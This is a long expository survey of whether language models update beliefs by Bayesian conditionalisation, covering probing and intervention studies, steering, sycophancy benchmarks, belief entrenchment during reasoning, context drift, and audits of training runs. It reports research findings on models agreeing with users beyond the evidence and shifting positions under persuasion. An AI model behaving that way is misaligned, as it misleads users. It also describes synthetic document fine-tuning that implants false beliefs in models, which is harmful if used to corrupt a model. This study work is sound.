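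The theory also predicts the attention weights. In this version of Mess3, a symbol's influence should be multiplied by 0.55 at each step, and the trained weights decayed at about that rate. The factor becomes negative if the process is unlikely enough to stay in its current state. When the probability of staying is 0.2, for example, an A makes state 1 less likely at the next step. The influence then changes sign at each step, which a single attention head cannot reproduce because its weights can't be negative. One-head networks performed worse on such processes, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is stronger evidence than a matching shape because the theory predicts when a network will fail and what will fix it.

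The results cover one small family of processes, and the formula fits less well when the symbols reveal the state more clearly. Piotrowski and colleagues also don't have a full mathematical account of the feed-forward step. But these networks reach nearly the same result as step-by-step updating by going back to all the symbols so far at every position. An auditor should therefore not expect to find an operation that takes the posterior from one position as the prior for the next.

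### Networks trained where the posterior is known

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) had already introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained to make Bayesian predictions using artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. For example, if half of the simulated wells with red strips contain lead, a network trained on them gets the lowest loss by answering 0.5 after a red strip. *ZEUS* (2025) explains that minimising this loss brings a network's predictions closer to the Bayesian ones without any explicit calculation of a posterior. The training objective is therefore a reason to expect Bayesian outputs, but it does not show how the network produces them.

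*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares network designs trained this way on tasks where memorising the answers is infeasible. In the first task, every sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain possible for a new input, so each should get a credence of 1/8. The second task uses a new five-state hidden Markov model for each sequence and gives the network the model's probabilities at the start. In the third, the network sees a list of pairs and has to recall the partner of a given item.

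For the first two tasks, the error is the average difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact posterior. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For example, eight equally likely outputs have an entropy of 3 bits.

| Design | Mapping, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba (running summary with input-dependent updates) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
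| LSTM (older design with a running summary) | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

A separate transformer, tuned for the hidden Markov task and trained on sequences of 20 symbols, reached an error of 0.000075 bits. Its error rose to 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. Agarwal and colleagues take this gradual rise as evidence that the transformer learned a general procedure rather than one for a fixed length.

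Very different distributions can have the same entropy, so they also compared whole distributions. For the hidden Markov task, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These figures can't both be right, because a KL divergence that small limits the total variation distance to about 0.007, but either would be a small error.

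The mapping task is weak evidence of Bayesian computation, because a network can get the exact posterior by giving equal probability to every output it hasn't seen yet. The hidden Markov task requires more, but Agarwal and colleagues describe its training target as the next symbol in one place and as the posterior over hidden states in another. If the target was the posterior, training directly taught the network to produce it.

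Agarwal and colleagues propose that the transformer's first layer lays out the possible hypotheses, the middle layers suppress those that conflict with the evidence, and the last layers make the credences more precise. Removing any one layer from the mapping network raised its error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. A transformer trained without attention in its top two layers did well on 20 symbols but had an error of 1.79 bits on 50. These experiments show that the parts are necessary, but the evidence for what each part does is less direct, since it comes mostly from patterns in the activations.

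Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about a fixed hypothesis but cannot track a changing state. This may be too strong, because Shai and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks, the broader class that includes LSTMs, did represent the belief states of the processes studied. Those networks had to learn one fixed process, while Agarwal and colleagues used a new one for every sequence. They themselves say that their comparison reflects what each design learned under standard training, not the limits of what it can do.

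### Decoded beliefs in a language model

Belief states also appear in networks not trained on hidden Markov models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that open-source language models represent these states linearly when the prompt contains a sequence generated by a hidden Markov model.

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the ingredients of Bayes' rule in the flight recommendation models, mainly Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to read the model's credences about a traveller's preferences before and after the last of the five choices, which served as the prior and the posterior. As a stand-in for the likelihood, they used the change in belief caused by the fourth choice. They also decoded the probability of recommending each flight. The results for the best layers were:

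| Decoded quantity | Bayes-taught model | Oracle-taught model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: KL divergence from the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Posterior: KL divergence from the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Change in belief: correlation with the true change | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Decoded best flight: agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 87% | 71% |

The beliefs became readable in layers 15 to 25 of the fine-tuned models, but not in the original model. The change in belief is a weak stand-in for the likelihood, because it already reflects both the prior and the likelihood. Decoding it doesn't show that the model multiplies the two.

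A model's behaviour tended to be better when its decoded flight probabilities were more accurate, but not when its decoded prior belief was. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to predict how far a model's actual flight probabilities would be from the Bayesian ones. The model's identity and the error in its decoded flight probabilities together accounted for 46% of the variation. When the error in the decoded prior was used instead, the figure was 2%. Some of this difference is expected, because the probe for flight probabilities reads activations at the point where the model is about to write its answer.

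Tsvilodub and colleagues warn against concluding that the beliefs don't matter. When two flights are almost equally good for a traveller, a model can have the right belief and still recommend the wrong one. They say that they cannot determine from the probes alone whether the belief has any causal role in the recommendation.

### Whether the probe computes the posterior itself

A probe learns from examples labelled with the correct posterior, so it might calculate the posterior from other information in the activations. A complex probe could learn all of Bayes' rule. Restricting probes to linear functions reduces this problem but does not remove it. The constrained belief of Piotrowski and colleagues is a sum with one term per symbol, so a linear probe could compute it from a network that only stored its input. In the example with A and B, the probe would then give 0.527 for state 2, while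 the exact posterior is 0.513.

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. In the version John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, researchers assign arbitrary labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real quantity, its success is weak evidence about the network. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that their probes passed such tests. The shuffled belief states in the Mess3 study served a similar purpose. But these controls do not fully answer the objection, because arbitrary labels can be hard to predict from stored input even when the posterior is easy to calculate from it.

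Comparing the network with an untrained or differently trained one is more informative here. On the same conversations, the probes recovered far less from the original Gemma 2 than from its fine-tuned versions, so fine-tuning must have made the beliefs easier to recover. But even a belief that the network computed itself may have no effect on its answer.

### Changing the belief and checking the output

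To test whether the output depends on a belief, researchers change the activations that represent it and check whether the output changes as the new belief requires. Hidden Markov models are useful for this because the right output is known exactly. In the worked example, the probability that the next symbol is A should be 0.33 after the network has seen A and then B. Replacing the network's belief at that point with its belief after A alone should raise the probability to 0.39, and moving the belief only halfway should raise it to about 0.36.

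The researcher has to specify which belief the activations represent. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) distinguishes the belief about the current state before its symbol arrives from the belief after it arrives. These are the second and last rows of the update table, where the credence in state 1 is 0.48 and 0.32 respectively. Comparing a correct network with the wrong belief would make it look faulty.

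*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies this method to transformers that predict two interacting agents. It replaces the representation of one agent's belief state with one from a different sequence, and finds that partial replacements produce intermediate predictions. This suggests the network has learned how predictions vary with beliefs instead of storing separate answers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* likewise reports that, in language models given hidden Markov sequences, the part of the activations that represents the belief state affects the predictions.

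Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the flight models by inserting beliefs about the traveller. For each preference, such as a strong preference for low prices, they averaged the activations from 500 conversations that supported it. They then blended this average into the activations of a new conversation and checked whether the recommendation changed when the Bayesian Assistant's would, and stayed the same otherwise. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, the Bayes-taught model scored 77% and the oracle-taught model scored 52%, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. In the upper layers, the probe could still read the belief, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation.

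The two models' beliefs also differed in quality. Inserting the Bayes-taught model's beliefs into the oracle-taught model raised its score from 52% to 61%, while the reverse lowered the Bayes-taught model's score from 77% to 61%. In a separate test, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave each model's decoded beliefs to the explicit Bayesian program, which then chose the flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by only 2 percentage points for the Bayes-taught model (to 86%) but by 9 points for the oracle-taught one (to 78%). The oracle-taught model therefore encoded useful information that it did not use when choosing flights. However, the researchers chose the layers and positions for inserting beliefs to suit the Bayes-taught model, so the insertion test may underestimate how much the oracle-taught model uses its beliefs.

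Changing one layer at one position had no effect. The researchers had to change eight layers across 33 tokens, which suggests that the belief is spread through the network. They also restricted the Bayes-taught model's attention. Its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84% to 56% when it had to pass its belief from round to round, and to 68% when it could only gather all the evidence at once. Like the one-layer transformers, the model seems to rely more on rereading the evidence than on carrying a posterior forward.

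An accurate probe can also lead researchers to intervene on the wrong activation. Suppose a network stores its log odds of lead in one activation, which determines its answer, and a copy a hundred times smaller in another activation that it never uses. A probe can read the log odds perfectly by multiplying the copy by 100, but changing the copy won't affect the answer. Penalising large weights when training the probe, a form of regularisation, would push it towards the activation that determines the answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested probes by intervention on the original Mess3 network from Shai and colleagues, and found that probes without regularisation favour features that fail such tests. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) therefore measures both how well a probe reads a belief and what happens when researchers replace the same part of the activations. It also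 does this for several rival algorithms, including simple ones that predict from the last one or two symbols. Without such rivals, an auditor might mistake a simpler method for Bayesian updating because the two make similar predictions.

Even an intervention on the right activations can fail if it puts the network in a state that no real input would produce. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models can represent posteriors over numerical quantities along curved surfaces. A straight line between two points on such a surface may leave it, so the midpoint between two activations may not represent a belief halfway between the original two. The study covers only numerical tasks, and according to the paper, suitable scales are harder to find for beliefs expressed in ordinary language.

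None of these interventions shows that a language model combines a prior with new evidence by Bayes' rule. To test that for the well, a researcher could change the model's represented prior from 0.2 to 0.5, then tell it about a red strip. If the model applies a likelihood ratio of 4, its credence should be 0.8, rather than the 0.5 it would reach from a prior of 0.2.

### Steering as a change of prior

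Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that prompts and changes to activations affect the same underlying belief. They studied activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations to make some behaviour more likely. The vector is usually the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts.

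In their main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered yes or no to whether it would say certain statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissistic or a nihilistic one. Half the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so a general push towards "yes" would not have looked like adopting the persona. The proposed model of the belief is:

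log odds of the persona = prior log odds + shift from steering + evidence from the examples

Bigelow and colleagues treat the shift as a change of prior because it is proportional to the steering strength and does not depend on the prompt. They fitted the model to some steering strengths and used it to predict the language model's answer probabilities at others. Across five personas, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities.

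The fit supports the claim that the two effects add up in log odds, but because it is a fit to outputs, it does not show that the network has a separate prior that steering changes. The simplest Bayesian model treats the examples as independent, so each adds the same amount of evidence on average. Here, the evidence from N examples instead grows as N^(1 − α), with α fitted to the data. If α were 0.5, 100 examples would count for only ten times as much as one. Some discounting is reasonable, since further answers from the same persona partly repeat what the earlier ones revealed.

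Because the effects add in log odds, the same steering can change a credence by very different amounts. A shift of 2 moves a credence of 0.01 to only 0.07, but moves 0.27 to 0.73. Steering that had little effect can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly once the prompt contains a few more examples. An auditor who sees only one answer cannot tell whether steering or the prompt changed it. The auditor can vary the number of examples and look for a shift in log odds that stays constant. On this account, such a shift would indicate a change of prior rather than a response to evidence.

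## Belief changes from social pressure, reasoning and training

A model's credences can also change when the prompt contains no stated evidence, such as when a user offers an opinion, the model reasons at length before answering, or a developer trains it on new data. Conditionalisation still limits how the credences may change, but the auditor has less information to calculate with than when someone reports a red test strip.

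### A user's opinion as evidence

If a well owner tells a chatbot that she thinks her water contains lead, her opinion may be informative. If 60% of owners with lead in their wells think they have it, and 30% of owners without lead do too, her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a conditionaliser should raise its probability of lead from 0.2 to 0.33. A model that moves to 0.6 shows sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user more than the evidence supports. Counting how often a model changes its answer after a user gives an opinion can't separate the warranted part of the shift from the excess.

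Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated them by attributing the same opinion to different people. They asked each model for its prior in some outcome and its likelihoods for a piece of evidence, and computed the reference posterior. They then asked for the model's own posterior under three conditions:

- The prompt gives the evidence alone.
- The prompt says that a named third party believes in the outcome because of the evidence.
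- The user says "I believe" in place of the third party's name.

The measure of sycophancy is the change in log odds between the last two conditions. If a model gives lead a probability of 0.55 when a neighbour believes in it and 0.7 when the user does, the log odds rise by 0.65, which nearly doubles the odds.

The tasks had no certain answers. Models predicted how 500 unfinished conversations would end and judged whether the actions in 500 scenarios were moral or socially acceptable. In one scenario, Anna skips a friend's distant wedding, and the evidence might be that she supports three children and can't take more days off. These are the shifts in log odds when each model stated one probability per question:

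| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Attributing it to the user instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

All six models moved further for the user than for the third party. The differences were all statistically significant but varied widely in size. The shift in the right-hand column would take the smallest Llama from 0.5 to 0.76, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only to 0.52.

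The comparison assumes that the user's opinion is no stronger evidence than a stranger's. A model might reasonably give it more weight, since someone who pastes in a conversation may have taken part in it. An auditor could check this assumption by asking the model how often users state such an opinion when it is true and when it is false, then using those answers as likelihoods.

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion moved models further from the reference posterior. Before anyone gave an opinion, the root-mean-square error already ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral. The user's opinion changed this error by −0.03 to +0.06, so most of the inconsistency did not come from sycophancy.

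The overall changes are small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. When a model had under-updated on the evidence and the user's opinion pushed it upwards, its error fell by 0.09 to 0.36, depending on the model. Atwell and colleagues describe such a model as right for the wrong reason. When a model had over-updated and the opinion pushed it further up, its error necessarily rose. The reference posterior does not account for the user's opinion, so the error measure penalises even a warranted response to it.

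Fine-tuning the smallest Llama on its own most Bayesian answers cut the extra shift for the user from 1.163 to 0.120, but raised the shift for a third party from about zero to 0.657. The trained model treated the two sources more alike, but shifted substantially towards both. When Atwell and colleagues took five samples per question, the total shift towards the user's opinion was larger after this training (0.774) than before it (0.505).

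### Reasoning without new observations

Thinking for longer gives a model no new observations, so strict conditionalisation doesn't allow its credences to change. The martingale property is a weaker requirement: reasoning may change a credence, but not in a direction that is predictable from the starting credence. For example, someone who can predict that an hour's thought will make her more confident should already be more confident.

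He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no correct answers. They collected credences before and after reasoning on many questions and fitted a straight line:

change in credence = constant + M × starting credence + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, it should be zero apart from sampling error. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Here is a system whose confidence tends to grow in whichever direction it already leans:

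| Starting credence | Average after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

An auditor finds the slope by multiplying each change by the starting credence's distance from its mean of 0.5, adding up the products (0.04), and dividing by the sum of the squared distances (0.20). This gives a score of 0.2. The changes average zero, so an auditor who looked only at the average would miss the pattern. A single answer would not reveal it either, because a rise from 0.8 to 0.86 may be justified.

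He and colleagues used forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. With step-by-step reasoning and no special instructions, the scores per reasoning step were:

| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
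| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Only GPT-4o's forecasting score does not differ significantly from zero. Small scores can add up over a long chain of reasoning. The average score for step-by-step forecasting across all prompts is 0.037. If each step increased a credence's distance from 0.5 by 3.7%, a credence of 0.8 would reach 0.93 after ten steps. Debate seems to help with forecasting. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero.

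In forecasting, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to be less accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, which is 0.25 for a model that always answers 0.5. With step-by-step reasoning, set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues found no such link for paper decisions, possibly because acceptance is a noisy standard of truth. The link in forecasting is only a correlation, and lack of knowledge about a question might cause a model both to reason one-sidedly and to forecast badly.

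The main doubt about the scores is whose credences they describe. GPT-4o read the reasoning one step at a time and, as instructed, gave its own probability as an independent observer. A positive score could therefore mean either that the reasoning was one-sided or that GPT-4o interpreted it to fit its own first opinion. Ratings by other models and two people correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but these judges may share the same tendency.

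Starting credences that are too cautious can also produce a positive score. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to statements of which 90% are true and 0.3 to statements of which 10% are true. If reasoning helps it recall relevant facts, its credences will on average move towards 0 and 1 and become more accurate. In the forecasting results, larger scores went with worse accuracy, which is evidence against this being the main explanation there.

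Noise has the opposite effect. If starting credences have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a system whose credences never change will score −0.1, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

### Drift over long contexts

A long conversation mixes opinions, reasoning and real evidence. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between opposing statements, gave them a task that filled their context, then asked again. For debate and persuasion, which lasted up to ten rounds, the questions concerned safety and moral dilemmas. For reading and web research, they concerned politics. The percentages of stated positions that shifted were:

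| Model | Debate | Persuasion by information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Some of these shifts may be warranted, since a good argument or a well-researched book can be evidence. Geng and colleagues did not compute a reference posterior, so the percentages show how easily the models move, not how far they should have moved. Comparing methods of persuasion is more informative, because appeals to empathy shifted 65.7% of GPT-5's positions and 29.3% of Claude's, close to the figures for information. Shifts like these would be hard to defend as conditionalisation on a factual question, though it is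 less clear what counts as evidence in a moral dilemma.

Geng and colleagues also had models choose actions that implied a position, such as picking a tool to complete a task. After debate, Claude's actions shifted in 40.0% of cases and its stated positions in 24.9%. GPT-5's stated positions shifted more often than its actions, at 54.7% compared with 40.6%. During persuasion, stated positions changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. An auditor who checks only stated positions, or stops after two rounds, could miss much of the change.

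*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from their intended behaviour levelled off in text-rewriting tasks and in a benchmark of multi-turn interactions, and that reminding models of the goal reduced it. This makes drift more predictable, but the study measured behaviour, not credences.

*BeliefShift* (2026) introduces a benchmark with a track that distinguishes evidence-based revisions from drift caused by conversational pressure. An auditor can make a simpler comparison by giving one copy of a model a long text about lead in wells and another copy an equally long text about something unrelated. Any consistent shift in the second copy's credence about lead in wells comes from the length or style of the context, since its text contains no evidence about lead.

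### Training as updating

Training data can contain evidence, but the procedure that changes the weights is not defined in terms of hypotheses or credences. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basis of most training methods, a program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error on a small batch of data. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with the next batch. A second pass over the same document changes the weights again, whereas a conditionaliser that learns the same proposition twice does not change its credences the second time. The order of the batches can also affect the final weights.

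Researchers have nevertheless found links between SGD and Bayesian inference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analysed SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards a good set of weights and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the weights it visits are approximately random draws from a Bayesian posterior over weights. In the analysis in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this would hold only if the noise in the steps were constant, equal in every direction and the right size overall.

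*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested the link on standard networks and datasets. It estimated how often SGD arrives at each function (a particular pattern of outputs) that fits the training data perfectly, and compared these frequencies with the functions' posterior probabilities given the same data. The two correlated well, so SGD behaved like a Bayesian sampler to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depended on the training method.

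Even if training sampled functions exactly from the Bayesian posterior, that would not make a single trained network a conditionaliser. If two functions have posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a Bayesian keeps both and weights their predictions accordingly, while training produces the first in 70% of runs and the second in 30%. An auditor usually has only one network, which is a single draw from the posterior, and the credences it states might be anything.

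A model trained on a statement can also fail to learn logically equivalent ones. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment from *The Reversal Curse* (2023), in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the models were given the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one. Each description applied to only one person, so each original sentence and its reversal express the same fact, and a coherent reasoner who became confident of one would become equally confident of the other.

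The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed text. The same evidence can therefore lead to different beliefs under different training methods.

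### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Researchers have deliberately implanted false beliefs in models to study how training can change specific beliefs. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and a developer trains another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

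They compared this method with a persuasive system prompt and with direct edits to the weights. The edits mostly failed. Both the prompt and the training made the model use the false fact in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. But when a second model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually kept it. Asking a similarly trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

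The trained model kept believing invented recent events and subtle technical errors, but its belief in some absurd claims was fragile. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the claim as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text. Conditionalisation predicts weaker belief in less plausible claims because they have lower priors. It does not predict that a model will use a claim in one task and reject it in another, unless the second task supplies new evidence.

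How confident the model ought to be is harder to determine, because it depends on whether the documents count as independent evidence. If each document independently doubled the odds of a claim, 40 documents would multiply them by about a trillion, and 40,000 would overwhelm almost any prior. But a reasoner who realised that all the documents came from one source would treat them as little more than a single report. Slocum and colleagues also told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. This lowered its belief only slightly, whereas a conditionaliser who trusted the message would have lowered it much more.

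The evidence from activations was mixed. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five dated before it. The probes' success does not prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, since they may have detected something else about the synthetic documents, such as frequent expressions of surprise.

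Training can also change how a model responds to later evidence. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a marked statement of its fact. They then put a new false fact in the same marker and tested whether the model acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it did so at a rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These beliefs were weaker when challenged than beliefs from training on a single fact. But because training greatly changed the effect of the same prompt statement, an audit of a model's in-context updating may no longer apply after further training.

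The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, also affected the model's beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model at three learning rates. At the lowest, the model believed a false fact only when the prompt contained it. At the two higher rates, its belief also rose when the prompt left it out. A conditionaliser's credence would depend on the documents and not on the learning rate, which isn't evidence about the fact.

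### Auditing a training run

To audit a training run, the auditor needs copies of the model from before and after it. The auditor writes a list of propositions in advance, asks each copy about them in fresh conversations, and repeats the questions in several wordings to measure noise. For training on documents about lead in a particular district, the list should include:

- Claims that the documents make directly, along with their negations.
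- The same claims in reverse, such as asking which district has a contaminated well as well as asking what is wrong with the well in that district.
- Consequences several steps away, such as the cost of replacing the district's pipes.
- Unrelated claims, which should not move.

Unrelated claims matter because training on a narrow topic can have broad effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real entities from fictional ones, while the model trained on many marked facts kept most of this ability.

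The comparison can reveal incoherent or misplaced changes, but it can't give a reference posterior for a direct claim. That would require the probability of the whole training set both if the claim is true and if it is false. The auditor could try to estimate these probabilities by stating each hypothesis in the old model's prompt and measuring the probability of the documents. But suppose there are 1,000 documents of 300 tokens each, and stating that the well contains lead makes each token 0.1% more likely on average. The combined likelihood ratio is about 10¹³⁰, but it would be about 10⁻¹³⁰ if the true effect were 0.1% in the other direction. An error in the per-token effect that is far too small to measure could therefore make the auditor nearly certain that the well has no lead when the correct posterior is nearly certain that it does.

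Better measurements would not solve the problem. Documents copy one another, so multiplying their probabilities counts the same evidence more than once. The developer also chose which documents to include, and the model has no agreed probability for that choice. Training on rewards instead of text may supply no proposition to conditionalise on, since a reward for a confident answer contains no statement about wells. Inferring a likelihood from the new credences doesn't help either, because some likelihood will fit almost any single change.

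An auditor who can afford more training runs can do a stronger test by training one copy of the model on reports that the well contains lead and another on matching reports that it does not. The two copies' credences that the well contains lead should end up on opposite sides of the starting credence. If both rise, perhaps because both sets of documents keep mentioning lead, no likelihoods for these two outcomes could make both changes conditionalisation. The auditor can also train further copies on the same documents in different orders to see how much of each change depends on the order. These runs are practical for a small fine-tune like those of Slocum and colleagues, but repeating the whole training of a large model would cost far too much for most auditors.

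## Cases where conditionalisation is the wrong standard

A system can fail an audit for conditionalisation while responding sensibly to a situation that the rule does not cover. Conditionalisation assumes that the system learns some proposition with certainty, that it already knows everything its beliefs imply, and that one of its hypotheses is true. When one of these assumptions is false, the auditor must determine which checks still apply.

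### Uncertain evidence

Suppose the well owner glimpses her test strip in poor light and becomes 70% confident that it is red. She can't conditionalise on "the strip is red", because she hasn't learned that. Richard Jeffrey's rule takes an average of the two credences she would have if she were certain of the colour:

new P(lead) = P(lead | red) × 0.7 + P(lead | not red) × 0.3

With her credences of 0.5 and 0.06, the result is 0.37. The rule applies only if the glimpse affects her credence in lead solely through the colour of the strip, so that both conditional credences stay the same. If she became certain of the colour, the rule would give the same answer as conditionalisation.

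Under Jeffrey's rule, the final credence can depend on the order of the evidence. If one glimpse sets the owner's credence in red to 0.7 and another sets it to 0.4, her final credence depends on which came last. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, virtual evidence, instead describes the strength of each glimpse with a likelihood ratio and then applies Bayes' rule as usual. The owner's odds on red rose from 0.32:0.68 to 0.7:0.3, a factor of about 5, so the glimpse is treated as about five times as likely if the strip is red as if it is not. Her credence in lead is again 0.37. A second, independent glimpse of the same strength would raise her credence in red to 0.92, and the order of the glimpses would make no difference.

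The auditor cannot check the factor of 5, because it is calculated from the change it is supposed to explain. If the owner had ended at 0.9 for red, the same calculation would have given a factor of 19. But the auditor can still check the step from colour to lead. However bad the light was, the owner's credence in lead should lie between 0.06 and 0.5. If she reports 0.7 for red, her credence in lead should be 0.37.

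Defenders of conditionalisation can reasonably reply that a language model can be certain that its prompt contained a given message, and that any doubt about what the message reports goes into the likelihoods. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) explains why he finds this kind of reply unsatisfying. In his example, three people each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one of the first two coins landed heads. If you learn this from a sign, the probability that all three landed heads is 1/6. If you see one of the first two land heads but can't tell whose it is, the probability is 1/4. A conditionaliser gets 1/4 by including the sighting in the evidence. Yablo says that nothing is definitively wrong with this, but that one can almost always invent a suitable evidence proposition after the fact, which doesn't help someone deciding how to update.

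### Changes of mind without a proposition

Jeffrey came to hold a broader view, radical probabilism, on which a change of mind can be rational without following from anything the person could state. The owner might think overnight about her neighbours' complaints and move from 0.2 to 0.35 without learning any new fact. The betting argument for conditionalisation doesn't count against her if neither she nor the bookmaker knows what she will think in the morning.

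Some constraints still apply, including the martingale property. Suppose the owner's credence in lead is 0.2 tonight, but she expects it to average 0.3 tomorrow. A bookmaker sells her, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 times tomorrow's credence. He also buys from her, for $20, a bet that pays $100 if there is lead. She considers both prices fair. If her credence tomorrow is 0.45, he pays her $45 on the ticket and sells the bet back to her for $45. These two payments cancel whatever her credence turns out to be, so she loses the $10 difference between tonight's prices.

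She also must not raise a credence from zero. Nor can her credence swing back and forth by a fixed amount for ever, since a bookmaker could keep buying bets from her when it is low and selling them back when it is high. If she has worked out beforehand how she would respond to a piece of evidence, she must follow Jeffrey's rule, or conditionalisation if the evidence is certain.

A network with fixed weights has a settled way of responding to each prompt, apart from the randomness in sampling its answers, and a developer can discover it by testing thousands of fresh copies. The network may be unable to predict its own responses, which is enough to protect it from the betting argument. But the people who deploy it can predict them, and have less reason to accept an update that nobody can justify.

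### Reasoning that takes time

The probability axioms require certainty about every logical truth. Whether 8,051 is prime follows from arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner would have a credence of 0 or 1 before doing any work. A person who has checked only that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it might reasonably have a credence of 0.4, since about four in ten numbers of that size that pass those checks are prime. She then finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and drops to 0. Conditionalisation can't describe this change, even if we treat the result of the multiplication as evidence, because a coherent reasoner would already have known the result.

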